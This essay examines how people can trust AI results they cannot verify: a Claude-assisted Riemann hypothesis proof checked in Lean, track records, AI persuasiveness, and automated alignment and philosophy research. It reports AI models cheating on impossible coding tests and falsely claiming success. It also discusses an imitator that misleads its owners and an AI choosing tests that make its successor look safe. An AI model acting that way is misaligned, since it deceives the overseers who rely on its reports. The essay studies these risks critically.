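The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

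This proof also settles one of the claims in OpenAI's October release, that the same function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. That follows immediately if the non-trivial zeros all have real part ½, so the claim is true even if OpenAI's argument for it contains a mistake.

Alpöge doesn't yet understand his whole proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he warned his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, but they wanted to know why it was true. Formal checking has made them nearly certain of the answer, but so far they have learned very little about the reason for it.

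### Successful predictions

Most questions outside mathematics have no formal proof to check, but their answers may still have consequences that people can observe. Suppose a machine in 1750 has learned to track quantities of heat. It predicts what happens when someone pours 1 kg of water at 80 °C onto half a kilogram of ice at 0 °C. In modern terms, the final temperature $T$ satisfies

$$4.18\,(80-T)=0.5\times334+0.5\times4.18\,T$$

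which gives about 27 °C. A chemist who treats heat and temperature as the same thing would expect 53 °C. The two can settle their disagreement with a thermometer, and the chemist doesn't need Black's distinction to read it.

Evidence from repeated successes builds up rather like evidence from repeated rounds with the two balls. A guess equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80 degrees would come within one degree of the truth about once in 40 attempts. Three such successes in a row would happen by luck about once in 64,000. But predictions that match what everyone already expects provide no evidence that the machine has anything new.

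The chemist can confirm only temperatures this way. Black thought of heat as a substance, but someone who thinks of it as energy would predict the same 27 degrees. The experiment therefore supports what the two theories share but can't be used to decide between them. Correct predictions for ice and water also wouldn't guarantee correct predictions for molten iron, since a machine might have learned a rule that holds only for the materials it was trained on.

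### Track records

When nobody can check an answer or its consequences, people may look at how often its source has been right before. This is sensible, but even a perfect record permits some errors. If a system has answered 100 questions correctly, a true error rate of 3% would still produce such a record about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100}\approx0.05$$

The calculation also assumes that the next question resembles the previous 100, but the questions people managed to check are often the easier or clearer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 84 out of every 100 OpenAI manuscripts are sound and that half of the sound ones have a complete Lean proof. The 42 with proofs would have a perfect record, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. The other 58 would include all 16 faulty ones, so more than a quarter of them would be wrong.

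Published results can also leave out failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A list of successes doesn't show how often the model reported a proof that turned out to be wrong.

When a question depends on a new concept, it is hard to tell which earlier cases are similar. Questions about melting and warming would have looked alike to a chemist in 1750, although the machine's advantage came from treating them differently. An imitator like the one in the diamond example of *Eliciting latent knowledge* could also answer correctly in every case its owners can judge and then mislead them in the others.

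### The feeling of having understood

A sudden sense of insight carries some information, but it can mislead someone listening to an AI explain its answer. In a 2016 study, Carola Salvi and colleagues found that people's solutions to puzzles were more often correct when they came in a flash than when people worked them out step by step. But those people had solved the puzzles themselves, rather than hearing the solutions explained. In a 2020 study, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave people claims with one scrambled word. Those who had an "aha" moment while unscrambling it rated the claim as more likely to be true, although the anagram had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

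AI can also be very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a June study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

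The advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to judge an unfamiliar idea by how convincing it sounds, because how quickly someone can supply information has little to do with whether their conclusion is true.

The study did not test scientific explanations, and persuading people is not the same as deceiving them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons. But conviction is evidence only to the extent that true explanations produce it more often than false ones. If a listener would be convinced by 90% of a machine's correct explanations and 80% of its incorrect ones, being convinced should raise an even chance that the explanation is right only to

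$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8}\approx53\%$$

Nobody has measured these two rates for current systems and unfamiliar scientific ideas. Until someone does, it is safer to ask listeners to apply an explanation to new cases, as the grandmasters had to.

### Relying on a source one cannot follow

Near the end of the *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. He still thinks knowledge is worth more, because people tend to lose correct opinions unless they work out why they are correct. Philosophers of science have a similar disagreement about how much understanding adds to a correct answer.

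Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if that person, by nature, could never know them all. He thought this created a new problem for science, because people had always been able, at least in principle, to judge a method by following it. In a 2020 essay for Aeon, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute worried that science was splitting between theories that people can understand and machines that predict extremely well but whose workings stay hidden.

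Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied to Humphreys in 2018 that people can have good reason to trust an opaque process if it is reliable. They proposed looking at how people tested the program, whether different models agree, how similar methods have performed and what experts think. Scientists already depend on such trust. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If knowing the result required checking all the work personally, nobody would know it.

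The source may not need to believe what it reports. Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils still seem to learn that modern humans evolved from earlier species. If Lackey is right, people could learn facts from a reliable machine without first settling whether it believes or understands anything.

The Riemann proof supports this side of the argument. Nobody has followed all 17 million lines, yet it would be strange to deny that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true. But Krakauer's worry still applies, since knowing that something is true is different from understanding why. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why a claim is true can explain the reasons in their own words and work out what would follow if those reasons were slightly different. Mathematicians who rely on the Lean certificate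 can't yet do this, and they would need to do it to use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

Tyler Burge, one of the strongest defenders of testimony, held that people may accept what others tell them unless they have reason for doubt, but he applied this only to messages they find intelligible. That condition matters more for a question nobody understands. Mathematicians meet it for the Riemann hypothesis, which they have understood since 1859. A chemist in 1750 could learn from a reliable machine that the sentence "ice absorbs a great deal of heat as it melts without warming" is true, and could bet on it and repeat it. But if the chemist took "heat" to mean whatever a thermometer shows, the sentence would sound like a contradiction, and the chemist would not yet know the fact it states.

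## Questions that neither proof nor experiment can settle

No experiment or proof can settle whether people have free will, or what it would mean for an AI system to have acceptable goals. A chemist in 1750 could study heat by putting a thermometer into ice and water, and mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. People who work on free will or acceptable AI goals can only argue, and they often suspect that they are arguing about the wrong question. The same is true of much of philosophy and part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

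### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, was one of the first organisations to study alignment. Its researchers call their aim "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018) defines in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. With the ordinary rules of algebra, the result is absurd:

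$$8+\infty=0+\infty\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 8=0$$

Georg Cantor gave mathematicians a better way to put the question by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight new items to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number $n$ with $n+8$. Everything has a partner, so adding the eight items has not changed the size of the collection.

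Subtraction doesn't work the same way. Removing every whole number from the whole numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight of them, although the two removed collections are the same size. The question "What is infinity minus infinity?" therefore presupposes a single answer that doesn't exist. Soares could see this at twenty, though he wasn't as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he had learned Cantor's concepts.

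Soares thinks alignment still lacks such concepts. AlphaGo deals only with a Go board, so nobody worries that it will take over the world. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", but Soares can't say exactly what that means. Ancient people reasoned well without the idea that physical equations describe the universe, so it can't require knowing that. Perhaps it means having a small internal model of reality, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count as such a model when a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that these questions are confused too.

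Mathematicians could test Cantor's definitions by proving theorems with them. MIRI had no equivalent test, and Soares concedes that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument. He wrote in 2018 that none of his colleagues expected their new line of research to fail soon. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. The questions behind it may still have been good, but a researcher's sense of becoming less confused is clearly not a reliable test.

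### Considerations that overturn a plan

A clear question can also be the wrong one to ask. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts.

One of Bostrom's examples is an administrator in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type every address by hand. This takes almost no effort and saves everyone time, but its main effect on the world might be to speed up AI research very slightly. If faster AI research is dangerous, the list may have made the world worse in expectation.

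Another argument could reverse the conclusion again. Perhaps the department also works on making AI safe, and benefits more from the saved time than its rivals do. Bostrom calls a series of such arguments a deliberation ladder. An AI system could help by finding further arguments, but nobody knows how many remain. If each one reverses the conclusion and the number left is as likely to be odd as even, the latest conclusion is as likely to be wrong as right. Real arguments are rarely so evenly balanced, but one more good argument doesn't always bring people closer to the right decision.

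### What makes philosophical reasoning good

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that anyone understands philosophical reasoning well enough to automate it safely. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. Metaphilosophy is the study of what that activity consists of and why it sometimes works.

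A proof can end a mathematical dispute, but a philosophical dispute may need any amount of further argument. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answers. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but an observer never learns whether the current answer is the last one.

Developers could train a model to imitate philosophers, but Dai thinks it would need to capture how people propose arguments, how they evaluate them, and how the debate changes the way they do both. Evaluation might be learnable. The other two seem harder, because there are few examples of truly new ideas to learn from and the changes happen inside people's heads. The tempting shortcut is to train only an evaluator and have a computer search for the arguments it rates highest.

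This search would favour the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an argument's rating $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{s}{2}$$

so half of a high rating is, on average, error. Searching through more arguments finds better ones in this simple case, but also raises the error in the winner's rating. An engineer would discover such an error when the bridge cracked. A philosopher might never discover it.

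Dai may be asking too much, since people have taught one another philosophy for over two thousand years without a theory of how it works. But a human pupil has a mind much like the teacher's and may pick up habits that neither could describe, while a model trained on published arguments might not.

One commenter on Dai's post objects that philosophers are bad at answering questions but good at asking them, especially at separating out a manageable part of a large question for a science to work on. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly describes philosophical reasoning as finding valid ways to divide a system into parts that people can study separately. On this view, a philosophical question is good if it eventually leads to a science. That is a real test, but it can take centuries, and some decisions about AI must be made sooner.

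### Research with a score and research without one

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, not by the skills it takes. In "number go up" research, they check whether some measurement improved. In normal science, they run experiments, test predictions and check mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it.

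Alignment researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users, and they can study experimentally how training on insecure code changes a model. They have no such test for a definition of agency, or for whether a list of possible dangers is complete.

Anthropic's automated researchers show how much AI can do when its work can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

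If a benchmark's score was $b_i$ before training and $s_i$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the agents tried to maximise

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-b_i}{1-b_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

over three to five benchmarks. Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Because the formula multiplies them, a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest.

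The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed on average 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the humans could not revise their one proposal. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results.

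People had already settled the hardest conceptual matters, however, when they chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. The study defines deception, for example, as stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". Someone had to decide what it means for a model to know something, and a rising score doesn't show that they decided well. An earlier version of the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title adds "well-characterized", an important restriction because the agents could work only on faults that people had learned to measure.

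Carlsmith hopes that success with testable research will help with research that can't be tested. He would have AI systems run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise other AI systems, including when they do conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this wouldn't first require major conceptual advances, just as people might build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves.

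Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgement errs in consistent ways. If people train a system by approving its work, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people overlook.

A confused question could make this worse, because it may have no right answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Programmers can catch this by running the code, but a philosopher who asked a confused question might get an equally false claim of success and have no such test.

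### Practice on old confusions

One substitute for a test is to practise on confusions that people have since cleared up, such as those about infinity or heat. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that a model has not seen. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a more ambitious plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. The developers would find out which ways of reasoning work best on questions with checkable answers, then trust those methods on questions whose answers cannot be checked.

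Most of the old confusions that people agree they have resolved were settled by an experiment or a proof, such as Black's measurements with a thermometer or Cantor's theorems. A system that practised on such cases might learn to turn every question into one about something measurable, which is a good habit in chemistry but could be a bad one in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog adds that good reasoning may not be enough if someone starts with the wrong moral intuitions.

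The leakage that affects vintage models is also a problem here, because any large collection of modern text contains Cantor's solution. Practice on solved problems is still useful for ruling systems out, since a system that couldn't resolve the confusion about infinity, even with hints, would be a poor guide to free will.

### Agreement between systems

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Developers could run several such programmes separately and trust the conclusions they converge on.

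Suppose five systems each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all five say yes, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5}\approx 98.6\%$$

Now suppose that on one question in five, something in their shared training makes them all give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. The probability falls to

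$$\frac{0.2(0.7)+0.8(0.7^5)}{0.2(0.7)+0.8(0.7^5)+0.2(0.3)+0.8(0.3^5)}\approx 82\%$$

A fairly small amount of shared error therefore removes most of the benefit of asking five systems. Real systems may share much more error than this, because developers train them on similar text and often reward similar answers. Mao's two AI judges, for instance, agreed with each other far more than with human raters.

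Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with research papers. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model is safe, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, they could be wrong together. Developers could reduce the overlap by using different training data and methods, though nearly all the data would still come from people. Agreement also can't reveal a class of problems that nobody has thought to test for. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two systems give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong or the question is faulty.

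### Smaller steps

People might be able to judge a long argument by breaking it into steps. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides until their dispute comes down to a point that a human judge can decide. This should work when the judge can understand each step but can't hold the whole argument in mind.

Carlsmith doubts that dividing a difficult evaluation into parts would always work. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Dividing the paper among them probably wouldn't help much. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some steps will still need difficult judgement, and that combining the verdicts requires knowing which of them depend on the same assumptions.

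When a question rests on a mistaken concept, people may also use that concept to judge every step of the reasoning. A chemist in 1750 would have said that a thermometer does not rise while ice melts, and that it shows how much heat has gone in. It follows that melting takes hardly any heat. Each step would have seemed obvious, although the claim about what a thermometer shows was wrong.

To measure how well such methods work, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding readers who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those readers catch them. This is one of the more practical proposals, but it covers only mistakes that researchers already know how to make.

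### Taking longer to think

If philosophy works but is slow, people could allow more time for it. Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the term "long reflection" for a period in which humanity, after making itself reasonably safe, thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible. Dai considers similar ideas, such as using global coordination to stop technological progress. A comment on his post describes a group of leading philosophers and AI researchers in a safe environment, who could delegate work to other reasoning processes but would be under no time pressure to do so.

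This approach has the advantage that nobody has to define good reasoning in advance. But like Schmidhuber's machine, the group would get no signal when it had reached the right answer. It might stop too early or settle on a shared mistake. Its members would also need protection from persuasive AI systems, which have already outperformed champion debaters. Competing countries would also have to agree to wait.

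Another danger, raised on a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, is that people might reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Many people once found it weird to oppose slavery. But some conclusions seem weird because they are wrong, so accepting every weird one would be no safer.

Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and proposes combining several of these methods and trusting them where they agree. Combining them would help most if they failed for different reasons, but people's present concepts affect nearly all of them, either through the training data or through whoever judges the results.

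### Choosing the questions

A system that picks the questions can influence the conclusions even if everything it says is true. Voting theory has a simple example. Three researchers must choose one of three plans. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. A chair who wants A can hold a vote between B and C, then one between the winner and A. B beats C by two votes to one, then loses to A by two votes to one. The chair can do this without lying, even when everyone votes honestly, and could get B or C just as easily by changing the order.

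Something similar could happen with research. Suppose an AI system proposes the safety tests for its successor and happens to choose areas where the successor does well. Even if every result were accurate, together they would make the successor look safer than it is. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to propose research directions and invent their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure would carry over into every later study that tried to improve it. They consider steering a body of research hard for people to supervise, because someone has to judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

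The system doesn't have to intend any of this. Anthropic's agents mostly improved on methods that were already popular, and 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery used one published technique. An agent with the same tendency could keep proposing popular questions.

People already depend on teachers, editors and funding bodies to frame questions, and they manage partly by comparing framings. They could do the same with AI by asking several systems what to study, or by asking one system for the best case against its own question. Bostrom's administrator would benefit from hearing both "How can the department work faster?" and "Should it work faster?", even without knowing the answer to the second. The three researchers could also protect themselves by voting on every pair of plans. They would find that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and realise that the order of the votes had decided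 the result.

This is a good reply when the list includes the important options. But a vote among A, B and C would not reveal a better plan that nobody had proposed, and several AI systems trained on much the same text could easily all omit that plan.
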